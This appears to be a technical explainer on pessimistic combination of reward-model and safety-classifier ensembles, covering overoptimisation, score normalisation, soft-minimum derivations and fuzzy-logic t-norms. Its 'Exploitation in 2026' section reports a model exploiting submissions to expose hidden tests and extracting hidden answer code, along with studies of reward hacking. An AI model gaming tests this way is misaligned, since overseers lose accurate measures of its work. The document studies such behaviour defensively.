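# Taking the most pessimistic of several scores: reward models and safety classifiers under exploitation

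## Why a learned score gets exploited and what pessimism means

Developers want language models to give helpful, true and harmless responses, but nobody can write those properties down as a formula. Developers therefore train a second model to rate the language model's responses, then train or select the language model for high ratings. A scorer is any learned model that rates an output. Scorers make mistakes, and searching for high scores tends to find those mistakes. One defence is to use several scorers, called an ensemble, and lower the combined score when they disagree. This is a pessimistic combination, and the simplest version takes the lowest score in the ensemble.

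### Reward models and safety classifiers

A reward model gives a response a numerical score. It usually learns from preference pairs: a prompt $x$, two responses, and a record of which response a human or AI rater preferred. Training fits the scores to these choices through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

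Here $r$ is the score. Equal scores predict an even split between raters, a one-point lead predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring response, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the fit. This is harmless with a single reward model but a problem when taking the minimum of several. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum is meaningless if each model has its own zero point. They add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

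Even on familiar data, the smaller reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained picked the summary that raters had preferred in only 66 to 71% of held-out pairs. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among raters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement among human annotators at 60 to 75%.

A safety classifier scores an input or output for harm and flags it if the score is above a threshold. It can learn from labels on single texts, so its scores don't have a floating zero point. Unlike with a reward model, a high score is bad, so being pessimistic with several classifiers means using the highest score. If the classifiers share a threshold, this is the same as flagging any text that at least one of them flags.

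### How selection turns errors into overestimates

Best-of-n is the plainest way to use a score. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, and the language model itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the model: it writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, over thousands of small updates. The usual objective is

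$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the model under training and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, takes the responses that the trained model writes and averages the logarithm of how much likelier they have become than under the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty. It puts a price, set by $\lambda$, on drifting away from the starting model. KL also serves as a rough gauge of how hard someone has optimised. For best-of-n it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, about 1.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for ten responses and 10 nats for 60,000.

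Suppose a model writes ten equally good responses, each with a true quality of zero. A reward model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one, so its scores are unbiased. If we select the response with the highest score, that score will overstate the response's quality by 1.54 on average. The average overstatement is 0.56 with two responses and 2.04 with thirty. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is unbiased.

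The example explains overestimation and nothing more. The winner is no worse than the other nine, so selection wasted effort and did no harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the point in general form. If true quality $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normal, then each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

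points of real quality. With equal variances half the gain is real. The share shrinks as the noise grows, but it stays positive, so under this kind of error pushing harder never makes the expected result worse.

True quality falls only if the reward model's errors depend on where the search goes. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Longer answers are better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and at those lengths longer is no longer better.

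### The gold-score experiment

Measuring a fall in quality requires knowing the true quality, and collecting enough human ratings is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its output, the gold score, as the true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised language models against the proxies by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, and this fall is called overoptimisation.

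With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ measures the early gain, and $\beta$ measures how quickly exploitation reduces it. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran best-of-n up to 60,000, so its fit at larger $n$ was a prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance.

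In this set-up the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the KL penalty, despite its popularity, worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

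The gold model is a weakness of this way of testing ensembles. It has the same GPT-3 architecture as its proxies, and any mistake they share is treated as correct, so it never shows up in the results. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the set-up also leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked what the amount of preference data changes. They work in a simplified model where the qualities of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. There the gain over the starting model cannot exceed

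$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, the data have nothing more to give and further optimisation can only exploit the proxy. In the experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score tracked $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The proof assumes nothing about how one turns the comparisons into a score. So in this model the ceiling also applies to an ensemble whose members all learn from the same comparisons: a cautious rule may help to reach the ceiling, but it cannot raise it.

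### Exploitation in 2026

Reward hacking is the wider term for getting a high score in any way that the people who set the task would not endorse, whether the score comes from a learned model or a test suite. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had run on the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

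METR was trying to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

That evaluation cannot show where the habit came from. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closer by comparing two sibling models on identical tasks. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a link with reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the same numbers suggestive, which seems fairer for a single pair of models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) put coding models in an environment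 where the answer could not leak, and nearly all of them looked for it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they had learned the shortcut in training environments where answers did leak.

### What the minimum guarantees

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses "pessimism" to mean lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain. In an ensemble, disagreement between members serves as a proxy for uncertainty. A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance of the members' scores from their mean, while taking the minimum uses only the lowest score.

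Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of a response $y$ and $s_i(y)$ the score from member $i$, on the same scale. The combined score is $c(y) = \min_i s_i(y)$. Then $c(y) \le q(y)$ exactly when $s_i(y) \le q(y)$ for some $i$, so the combined score overestimates a response only if every member does. The member that prevents an overestimate can differ from one response to the next. With the mean, one inflated score can push the result above $q(y)$ even when every other member is accurate.

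Suppose the condition holds at every response that the optimiser can reach, and let $y^*$ be the response with the highest combined score. For any other response $y$,

$$q(y^*) \ge c(y^*) \ge c(y)$$

The winner's quality is at least as high as its score, so the disappointment from the ten-response example is gone. But optimisation can still lower quality, even though Coste and colleagues write that it will not result in overoptimisation so long as one member does not overestimate the true reward. Suppose one response has quality 0.9 and combined score 0.2, and another has quality 0.3 and combined score 0.3. Neither is overestimated, yet an optimiser that moves from the first to the second raises the score and loses two thirds of the quality.

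The trouble in that example is that a good response gets a low score, which the one-member condition does not prevent. If $y$ in the inequality is the best response available, the loss from choosing $y^*$ instead is at most $q(y) - c(y)$, the amount by which the ensemble underrates the best response. The condition does not limit that amount, and adding a member can lower the minimum but never raise it. On a scale where quality is never negative, an ensemble that scores everything zero meets the condition but is useless for choosing between responses. This is also a problem in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the minimum on language models and found it inferior to the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation.

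The condition must also hold for every response that the optimiser can reach, and a large enough search breaks it even when the scorers err independently. Suppose five scorers with independent, symmetric errors rate the equally good responses from the earlier example. All five overestimate a given response with probability 1/32. The chance that they all overestimate at least one response is 27% among ten responses and 96% among a hundred, and such a response will then win. Taking the lowest score still helps, because the winning response is overestimated by less than it would be with a single scorer.

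It is also optimistic to assume that the members' errors are independent. Eisenstein and colleagues show two real responses from a dialogue model. One was off topic, and one member scored it highly, but the others could correct that error. The other was wordy and did not answer the question, yet every member scored it as good. Taking the minimum helps with individual errors like the first, but neither it nor any other rule that uses only the members' scores helps with shared errors like the second. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also concludes from earlier work that different training seeds, or even different models, do not guarantee different errors at the points that optimisation reaches.

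### Two jobs and two exploiters

People take the minimum of several scores for two reasons, and the argument above applies to only one of them. That reason is to hedge against error when all the scores estimate the same quality. For example, five reward models that all estimate helpfulness should agree, and if their scores differ, at most one score can be exactly right.

The other use of the minimum is to combine scores for different requirements. A reply can score 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.3 for accuracy without either scorer being wrong. Taking the lower score expresses a value judgement that harmlessness does not make up for a false answer, much as fuzzy logic uses the minimum for "and". This gives weaker protection against scoring errors, because each requirement depends on its own scorer. If the accuracy scorer overrates a false answer, the harmlessness scorer may correctly rate it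 highly too, and the minimum stays high. A developer who wants both kinds of caution needs several estimates for each requirement.

It also matters who or what is searching for the scorer's mistakes. During training, a model gets a score for each response and shifts towards whatever raised it. The model can exploit mistakes this way without intending to cheat. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for deliberate manipulation, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it. The developer still controls this search and can add a KL penalty, stop training early, or collect new ratings and retrain the scorer. They can judge the outcome by the average quality of the model's responses.

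A person trying to get harmful content past a safety classifier chooses the inputs to a fixed filter, and no KL penalty keeps those inputs close to ordinary ones. The person may learn only whether the filter blocked an attempt, but can keep trying, and a single success may be enough. A low average error rate therefore gives little assurance of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's evaluation looks more like this person than like a model in training, because the tests stayed fixed and the model chose what to submit.

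## Combining several estimates of the same quality

Suppose a developer has five reward models that all estimate helpfulness and wants to combine their scores into one. The developer has to make the scores comparable before choosing a rule for combining them, because some rules give arbitrary results when the models use different scales.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

The constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves free for each prompt can decide which response wins under the minimum. Take one prompt, two responses P and Q, and two members:

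| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Member 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Minimum | −3 | −1 |

Member 1 scores response P at 6 and response Q at 5, while member 2 scores them at −3 and −1. Member 2's scores are lower for both responses, so they are the minimums, and Q wins. Adding 10 to both of member 2's scores leaves its fit to the training data unchanged but raises them to 7 and 9. Member 1's scores are then the minimums, and P wins.

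The mean doesn't have this problem, because adding 10 to one of the two members' scores raises the mean of every response by 5 and doesn't change their order. Measures of disagreement do have it. Before the shift, the members are 9 points apart on P and 6 on Q. Afterwards, they are 1 point apart on P and 4 on Q. A rule that penalises disagreement would therefore penalise P more before the shift and Q more after it.

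One remedy is to fix the constant during training. With the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues add, the loss for one preference pair is

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) + \eta\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$$

where $r^+$ is the score of the preferred response, $r^-$ the score of the other and $\eta$ a small positive number. The second term settles the constant, because it is smallest when the two scores sum to zero. In the example, member 1 would give P and Q scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and member 2 would give them −1 and 1. The minimum is then −1 for P and −0.5 for Q. Q wins, and this time the reason is that member 2's preference is stronger. (Eisenstein and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that they maximise, which would push the sum away from zero. Anyone copying that formula should subtract the term.)

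The penalty acts only on prompts in the training data, so members may extrapolate their zero points differently on new prompts. A developer who has downloaded finished reward models cannot apply it at all, because it works during training. In both cases the developer can correct the scores afterwards, for example by choosing a reference response for each prompt and subtracting each member's score for the reference from its scores for other responses. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses this centring. Each member's centred score then estimates how strongly raters would prefer the response to the reference.

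An error in a member's score for the reference response shifts all of that member's other scores for the same prompt. Using the average score of several responses as the reference reduces this error. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for language models that learn directly from preference pairs, where a response's score depends on how much training has raised its probability. For each member, the method averages the member's scores for responses to the same prompt, drawn from data the member did not train on, and subtracts that average from the member's score. It then takes the minimum across members.

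Members can also differ in their units, with one spreading its scores over 2 points and another over 20. The usual correction is to standardise each member's raw score $s_j$:

$$r_j = \frac{s_j - \mu_j}{\tau_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\tau_j$ are typically the mean and standard deviation of member $j$'s scores on held-out responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* keeps these responses separate from the data used for training, search and final evaluation.

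Standardising gives every member the same spread, even one whose scores are mostly noise. Isotonic calibration avoids this by fitting a non-decreasing curve for each member that maps its raw scores to a common target, such as human ratings of held-out responses. If a member's scores carry no information about quality, its curve is nearly flat at the average rating. That member should be removed, because when the ensemble takes the minimum, it would cap the score of every good response near that average.

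*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* warns that replacing scores with ranks does not by itself justify adding or averaging them across ensemble members. Neighbouring responses end up one rank apart whether their scores differ by 0.1 or by 4.

A single $\mu_j$ for each member also can't remove a constant that varies by prompt, as the same paper points out, and whatever remains shows up as disagreement. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses, therefore rescales each reward model's scores within each prompt. This suits best-of-n, where each prompt has many responses. It is riskier when all the candidates are about equally good, because dividing by a tiny spread turns small random differences into large ones.

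### Eight rules and two responses

From here on, the scores share a zero point and a unit. Let $s_1, \dots, s_m$ be the scores that $m$ members give to one response, and $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(m)}$ the same scores in ascending order. The mean and variance are

$$\bar s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i s_i, \qquad v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2$$

Five members score two responses to the same prompt:

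- Response A: 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2
- Response B: 4.0, 3.8, 3.9, 0.2, 4.1

The members nearly agree that A is decent. Four of them rate B much higher, and the fourth member rates it as poor.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar s$ | 2.00 | 3.20 | B |
| Median | middle score | 2.00 | 3.90 | B |
| Minimum | $s_{(1)}$ | 1.80 | 0.20 | A |
| Variance penalty, $w = 0.5$ | $\bar s - w v$ | 1.99 | 2.07 | B |
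| Mean minus standard deviation | $\bar s - \sqrt{v}$ | 1.86 | 1.70 | A |
| Low quantile, $q = 0.4$ | $s_{(k)}$ with $k = \lceil qm \rceil$ | 1.90 | 3.80 | B |
| Lower-tail mean, $\alpha = 0.4$ | average of the $\lceil \alpha m \rceil$ lowest scores | 1.85 | 2.00 | B |
| Soft minimum, $\beta = 1$ | $-\beta \log\big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i e^{-s_i/\beta}\big)$ | 1.99 | 1.72 | A |

The mean and the median are not pessimistic rules. The median is harder to exploit than the mean, because if two of five members give arbitrary scores, the median stays within the range of the other three. But it treats low and high outliers alike, so B's median would be 3.9 even if the fourth member had scored B −100.

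The minimum has no coefficient to tune, which Coste and colleagues count as a major advantage. But the number of members implicitly controls how pessimistic it is, as discussed in the section on setting pessimism.

B wins narrowly under the variance penalty. A coefficient above about 0.54 would reverse the result, and so would a different definition of variance. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squares by $m$, as above, while Hahami and colleagues divide by $m-1$. With five members, dividing by $m-1$ makes the variance a quarter larger, which lowers B to 1.79 and leaves A at 1.99, so A wins with the coefficient still at 0.5.

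The scale of the scores also matters. If every member's scores double, the variance quadruples. The penalised scores become 3.96 for A and 1.88 for B, so A wins, even though doubling does not change how the members compare the two responses. A coefficient from one paper therefore means little for reward models with a different spread. The same is true of the soft minimum's $\beta$. Under the other rules in the table, the combined score doubles when the members' scores double.

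With so few members, a low quantile is coarse. Under the table's definition, the 20% quantile is the minimum, and the 40% quantile ignores the dissenting member. Many software packages instead interpolate between neighbouring scores. One common version of this method gives a 20% quantile of 1.88 for A and 3.08 for B, so a library's default setting can determine whether A or B wins. The lower-tail mean changes less abruptly because it averages the lowest scores. Zou and colleagues define it for scores that one reward model gives to several rewordings of the same response, but the formula works equally well across members.

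The variance and the standard deviation also count an unusually high score as disagreement. Suppose the fifth member raises its score for A from 2.2 to 5.2 while the others stay the same. The mean rises to 2.6, but the combined score falls to 1.75 with the variance penalty and to 1.30 with the standard deviation subtracted. Both results are lower than any member's score. A developer may want this, since one very high score can be a sign of exploitation. But it means that a response can lose because one member scored it higher. The minimum and the soft minimum never fall when a member's score rises; here the minimum stays at 1.80 and the soft minimum rises to 2.16.

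Eisenstein and colleagues write that a combining rule should return a lower score when members disagree. Two of the four rules they tried, the mean and the median, don't do this.

### If the low score was the mistake

The fourth member's low score for B could reflect a real flaw or a mistake. Suppose it is a mistake, and B is really worth about 3.95, the average of the other four scores. The minimum, the soft minimum and the mean minus standard deviation then all select a response worth about 2.0, nearly two points less than B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters shown both responses would prefer B about 88% of the time.

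If the fourth member was right instead, B is worth 0.2, and choosing it over A loses 1.8 points. The two mistakes cost about the same, so the choice comes down to how likely the dissenter is to be right. Call that probability $p$. B's expected quality is

$$0.2\,p + 3.95\,(1-p)$$

which falls below A's 2.0 once $p$ exceeds 0.52. A developer who wants the best expected result should choose A only if the lone dissenter is more likely right than the four others together.

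The mean corresponds to $p = 0.2$, one vote in five. For ordinary responses and members with independent errors, even that may give the dissenter too much weight, since four scorers would rarely all be wrong and still agree to within 0.3 points. The dissenter is more likely to be right if B came first among 10,000 draws, because such a search tends to find responses that happen to fool most members. Members trained on the same preference data are also more likely to be fooled together. The same five scores can therefore justify choosing B after little search and A after a lot. None of the rules in the table takes the amount of search into account, so the developer has to do so when choosing the rule or its coefficient.

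Taking the minimum does more harm when the same member makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose one member underrates short answers. Its score becomes the minimum for almost every good short answer, and a language model trained on that score will learn to avoid them. Taking the mean of five members would reduce the error to a fifth of its size. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

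Zou and colleagues limit this loss with a two-stage rule. It computes a cautious score for each candidate, keeps every candidate within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, and picks from these the one with the smallest standard deviation. Disagreement can then decide between close candidates, but the winner's first-stage score is never more than $\varepsilon$ below the best. If the first stage used the plain mean with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, B would win, because A is 1.2 points behind and would be dropped before the second stage.

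### One formula behind several rules

In June 2026 Hahami and colleagues showed that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all follow from one calculation. It imagines an adversary who wants the combined score to be as low as possible and can change how much belief each member gets. Belief starts out equal, $1/m$ for each member. The adversary may replace it with any weights $q_i$ that sum to one, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The combined score is what remains after the adversary has done its worst:

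$$\tilde s = \min_{q} \Big\{ \sum_i q_i s_i + \beta \sum_i q_i \log(m q_i) \Big\}$$

The first sum is the expected score under the new weights, and the second is the KL divergence. Without the KL term, the adversary would put all the weight on the lowest score.

To find the best weights, take the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ and require the weights to sum to one. This gives

$$s_i + \beta\big(\log(m q_i) + 1\big) = \text{a constant that is the same for every } i$$

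and therefore

$$q_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\beta}}$$

A member's weight falls exponentially as its score rises. Now write $C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j e^{-s_j/\beta}$, so that $\log(m q_i) = -s_i/\beta - \log C$. Substituting this into the KL term produces $-\sum_i q_i s_i - \beta \log C$. The first part cancels the expected score, which leaves

$$\tilde s = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i e^{-s_i/\beta}\Big)$$

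This is the soft minimum from the table. For response B with $\beta = 1$, the adversary moves 91% of the belief to the fourth member. That lowers the expected score from 3.2 to 0.52 and adds a penalty of 1.20, for a total of 1.72. For response A the members almost agree, so shifting belief barely changes the score, which stays at 1.99. The adversary can shift belief only among scores that some member gave. If all five members rate a bad response at 4, the result is 4 for every value of $\beta$.

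When $\beta$ is very large, shifting belief costs too much, the weights stay equal and the formula gives the mean. For a very small $\beta$ it helps to take the lowest score out of the sum:

$$\tilde s = s_{(1)} - \beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i e^{-(s_i - s_{(1)})/\beta}\Big)$$

The sum lies between 1 and $m$, so the soft minimum exceeds the minimum by at most $\beta \log m$ and converges to it as $\beta$ goes to zero.

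The variance penalty appears when the five separate scores give way to a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For a normal distribution the average of $e^{-s/\beta}$ is $\exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2))$, and so

$$\tilde s = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance penalty with coefficient $w = 1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 1$ the coefficient is 0.5, so the table already contains both the exact formula and its normal approximation. They produce different winners, because B scores 1.72 under the first and 2.07 under the second. The normal approximation fits B poorly because four of its scores are close together and one is far below. The next term in the expansion, which corrects for skew, subtracts another 0.84 and overshoots to 1.23. Hahami and colleagues take the past success of the variance penalty as a hint that the scores in real ensembles are reasonably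 symmetric with a single peak. That may hold for most responses, but it fails when one score is far below the rest, which is one of the cases pessimism is meant to handle.

The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation comes from a different restriction on the adversary. Zou and colleagues use the chi-squared distance between the new weights and the equal ones, and give the adversary a fixed budget $\rho$ instead of charging for each shift:

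$$m \sum_i \Big(q_i - \frac{1}{m}\Big)^2 \le \rho$$

The worst expected score within this budget is $\bar s - \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{v}$, provided that the weights it requires are all positive. With $\rho = 1$, the adversary puts 60% of the belief on B's dissenter, which is above the break-even point of 52%, so this rule also picks A. The formula gives 1.86 for A, which is slightly lower than the true worst case because it relies on an impossible negative weight for the member that scored 2.2.

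Zou and colleagues also give a statistical reason for subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. With $n$ independent ratings of each of $N$ candidates, the result is, apart from a smaller correction, a lower bound on each candidate's true average quality. The bound holds for all candidates at once with probability $1-\delta$ if the multiplier is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)/n}$, which grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of ratings. But the guarantee requires independent ratings, and ensemble members trained on the same data don't provide them. Zou and colleagues explicitly do not claim the guarantee for reward model scores.

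They had also derived the soft minimum earlier in 2026. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value makes their rule more pessimistic. They started from disagreement between people. Two raters with different tastes can give different scores without either being wrong. In that case, a low soft minimum means that some readers will dislike the response, which is a different problem from a faulty scorer. In another version, they apply the formula across three reward models to choose among candidate responses.

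The derivation doesn't show that pessimism is correct. Hahami and colleagues also present a Bayesian version, without an adversary, in which the language model's best policy depends on $\beta \log\big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i e^{s_i/\beta}\big)$. This is the same expression with the signs reversed, and it raises the score when the estimates disagree, so B would score 3.74, more than its mean. The case for pessimism rests instead on the fact that optimisation selects for overrated responses.

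### Choosing the coefficient

The formula seems to offer a way to set the variance penalty without tuning. Reinforcement learning already has a KL penalty, with the coefficient $\lambda$ from the previous section, and Hahami and colleagues propose setting $\beta = \lambda$, which would make the variance coefficient $1/(2\lambda)$. They say that $\lambda$ limits how far the language model moves while $\beta$ limits how far the adversary moves, and that they tie the two for simplicity.

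The result is hard to reconcile with practice, since Coste and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.5 with a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the proposal would prescribe 50. With a coefficient of 50, response B scores about −110, and even response A, on which the members almost agree, drops to 1.0, below its lowest individual score of 1.8. Hahami and colleagues warn of this problem themselves. They plot a ten-member ensemble in which eight members rate a suspect response highly and two flag it, and for small $\beta$ the normal approximation falls below all ten scores. No assignment of probabilities to the members could justify such a value. The exact formula never falls below the lowest score. With $\beta = 0.01$ it gives 1.82 for A and 0.22 for B, each very close to that response's lowest score.

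A second warning concerns the variance itself. If members' scores follow a normal distribution, the relative error of a variance estimated from $m$ of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m-1}}$$

or about 71% for five members. Ten members bring it down to 47%, and getting to 10% would take about 200. Had the developer trained five other members in the same way, the penalty on the same response could easily have been half as large or nearly twice as large.

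Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of members gives even worse estimates of the higher terms. With few members, the exact formula tends to come out too high, because a small sample often misses the rare low score that would have dominated the average. This bias grows as $\beta$ shrinks. Even so, the exact formula looks safer for a real ensemble at a small $\beta$, because it always stays between the minimum and the mean.

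Both versions assume that disagreement between members is a fair measure of how wrong they might be. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary preference training undermines this assumption. A pair on which 51% of raters agree gets the same label as one on which 99% agree, so the reward model never learns which judgements were close. They suggest training on the raters' confidence instead. When occasional extreme scores make the average of $e^{-s/\beta}$ unstable, they suggest using a low quantile or a lower-tail mean.

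Their paper is purely theoretical and does not test the proposed default. They suggest that a freely tuned coefficient may have been making up for badly calibrated reward models. They also allow $\beta$ to be a multiple of the KL penalty coefficient, but matching Coste and colleagues' setting would take a multiple of 100, which the derivation gives no way to predict.

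## Combining scores for different requirements

A reply to a medical question should be helpful, harmless and accurate. Scores for these requirements can differ without any scorer being wrong, so the developer has to decide how much a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Averaging lets a gain on one requirement fully offset an equal loss on another, so a reply that gains 0.2 in harmlessness can lose 0.2 in accuracy and keep the same overall score. Stricter rules come from fuzzy logic, which grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 work on sets with degrees of membership.

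### "And" in fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true), so "this reply is accurate" might be true to degree 0.3. Zadeh combined two degrees by taking the lower one. Logicians now treat the minimum as one member of a family called t-norms, short for triangular norms. As van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, define it, a t-norm $T$ turns two numbers between 0 and 1 into one and meets four conditions:

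- $T(a,b) = T(b,a)$, so the order of the requirements doesn't matter.
- $T(a,T(b,c)) = T(T(a,b),c)$, so their grouping doesn't matter either.
- Raising $a$ or $b$ never lowers the result.
- $T(1,a) = a$, so a requirement that the reply meets perfectly has no effect.

The average fails the last condition, since the average of 1 and 0.3 is 0.65, not 0.3. This condition is useful when a requirement doesn't apply to a prompt. A poem needs no citations, but if a citation scorer gives it 0.1, the minimum is at most 0.1 however good the poem is. Setting the citation score to 1 removes the requirement. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) uses the same method to drop conditions that a rule does not need.

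Three t-norms matter here:

$$\min(a,b), \qquad a \cdot b, \qquad \max(0,\ a+b-1)$$

The third is named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. The minimum is the largest of all t-norms. Raising $b$ to 1 cannot lower the result, so $T(a,b) \le T(a,1) = a$, and by symmetry $T(a,b) \le b$. The minimum gave the lowest score for both responses in the previous section's table, but it is the most lenient of these "and" operators. It is also the only t-norm that always returns $a$ when both inputs are $a$. Any t-norm with that property satisfies $T(a,b) \ge T(a,a) = a$ whenever $b \ge a$, and since $T(a,b) \le a$ as well, it must equal the minimum.

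### How far the requirements overlap

Probability gives the three operators a more concrete meaning. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would call a reply harmless and 60 would call it accurate. The number who would call it both depends on how much the two groups overlap. If they are the same 60 people, the number is 60, which is the minimum of the two scores. If the two judgements are independent, it is 36, which matches the product (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). The Łukasiewicz value is the lowest possible number, 20, which occurs when the 40 raters who wouldn't call the reply harmless and the 40 who wouldn't call it accurate are all different people.

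These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For two events $A$ and $B$ with probabilities $a$ and $b$,

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

The upper bound holds because two events can't be more likely to occur together than either is alone. The lower bound holds because $P(A \text{ or } B) = a + b - P(A \text{ and } B)$ cannot exceed 1. Fuzzy logic permits even stricter operators. Van Krieken and colleagues list one, the drastic product, that returns 0 unless one of the inputs is exactly 1. It would combine two scores of 0.9 into 0, although two events that each have probability 0.9 must occur together at least 80% of the time.

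With $n$ requirements, the lower bound becomes $\max(0,\ \sum_i a_i - (n-1))$, so the shortfalls from 100% add up. If 98% of raters accept a reply on each of ten requirements, at least 80% accept it on all ten, however the requirements depend on each other. This guarantee holds only if the scores are calibrated probabilities, which raw reward model scores are not.

The table compares the three operators with the average on four replies.

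| Rule | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.6 | Ten at 0.9 | Nine at 1.0, one at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The average is the same for the lopsided reply and the balanced one. The minimum and the product are both higher for the balanced reply, and the gap is larger with the minimum. The Łukasiewicz t-norm also gives the two replies equal scores, though lower ones than the average does, since above zero it depends only on the sum of the scores. It is stricter than the minimum and the product, but it still lets a reply offset a loss in accuracy with an equal gain in harmlessness.

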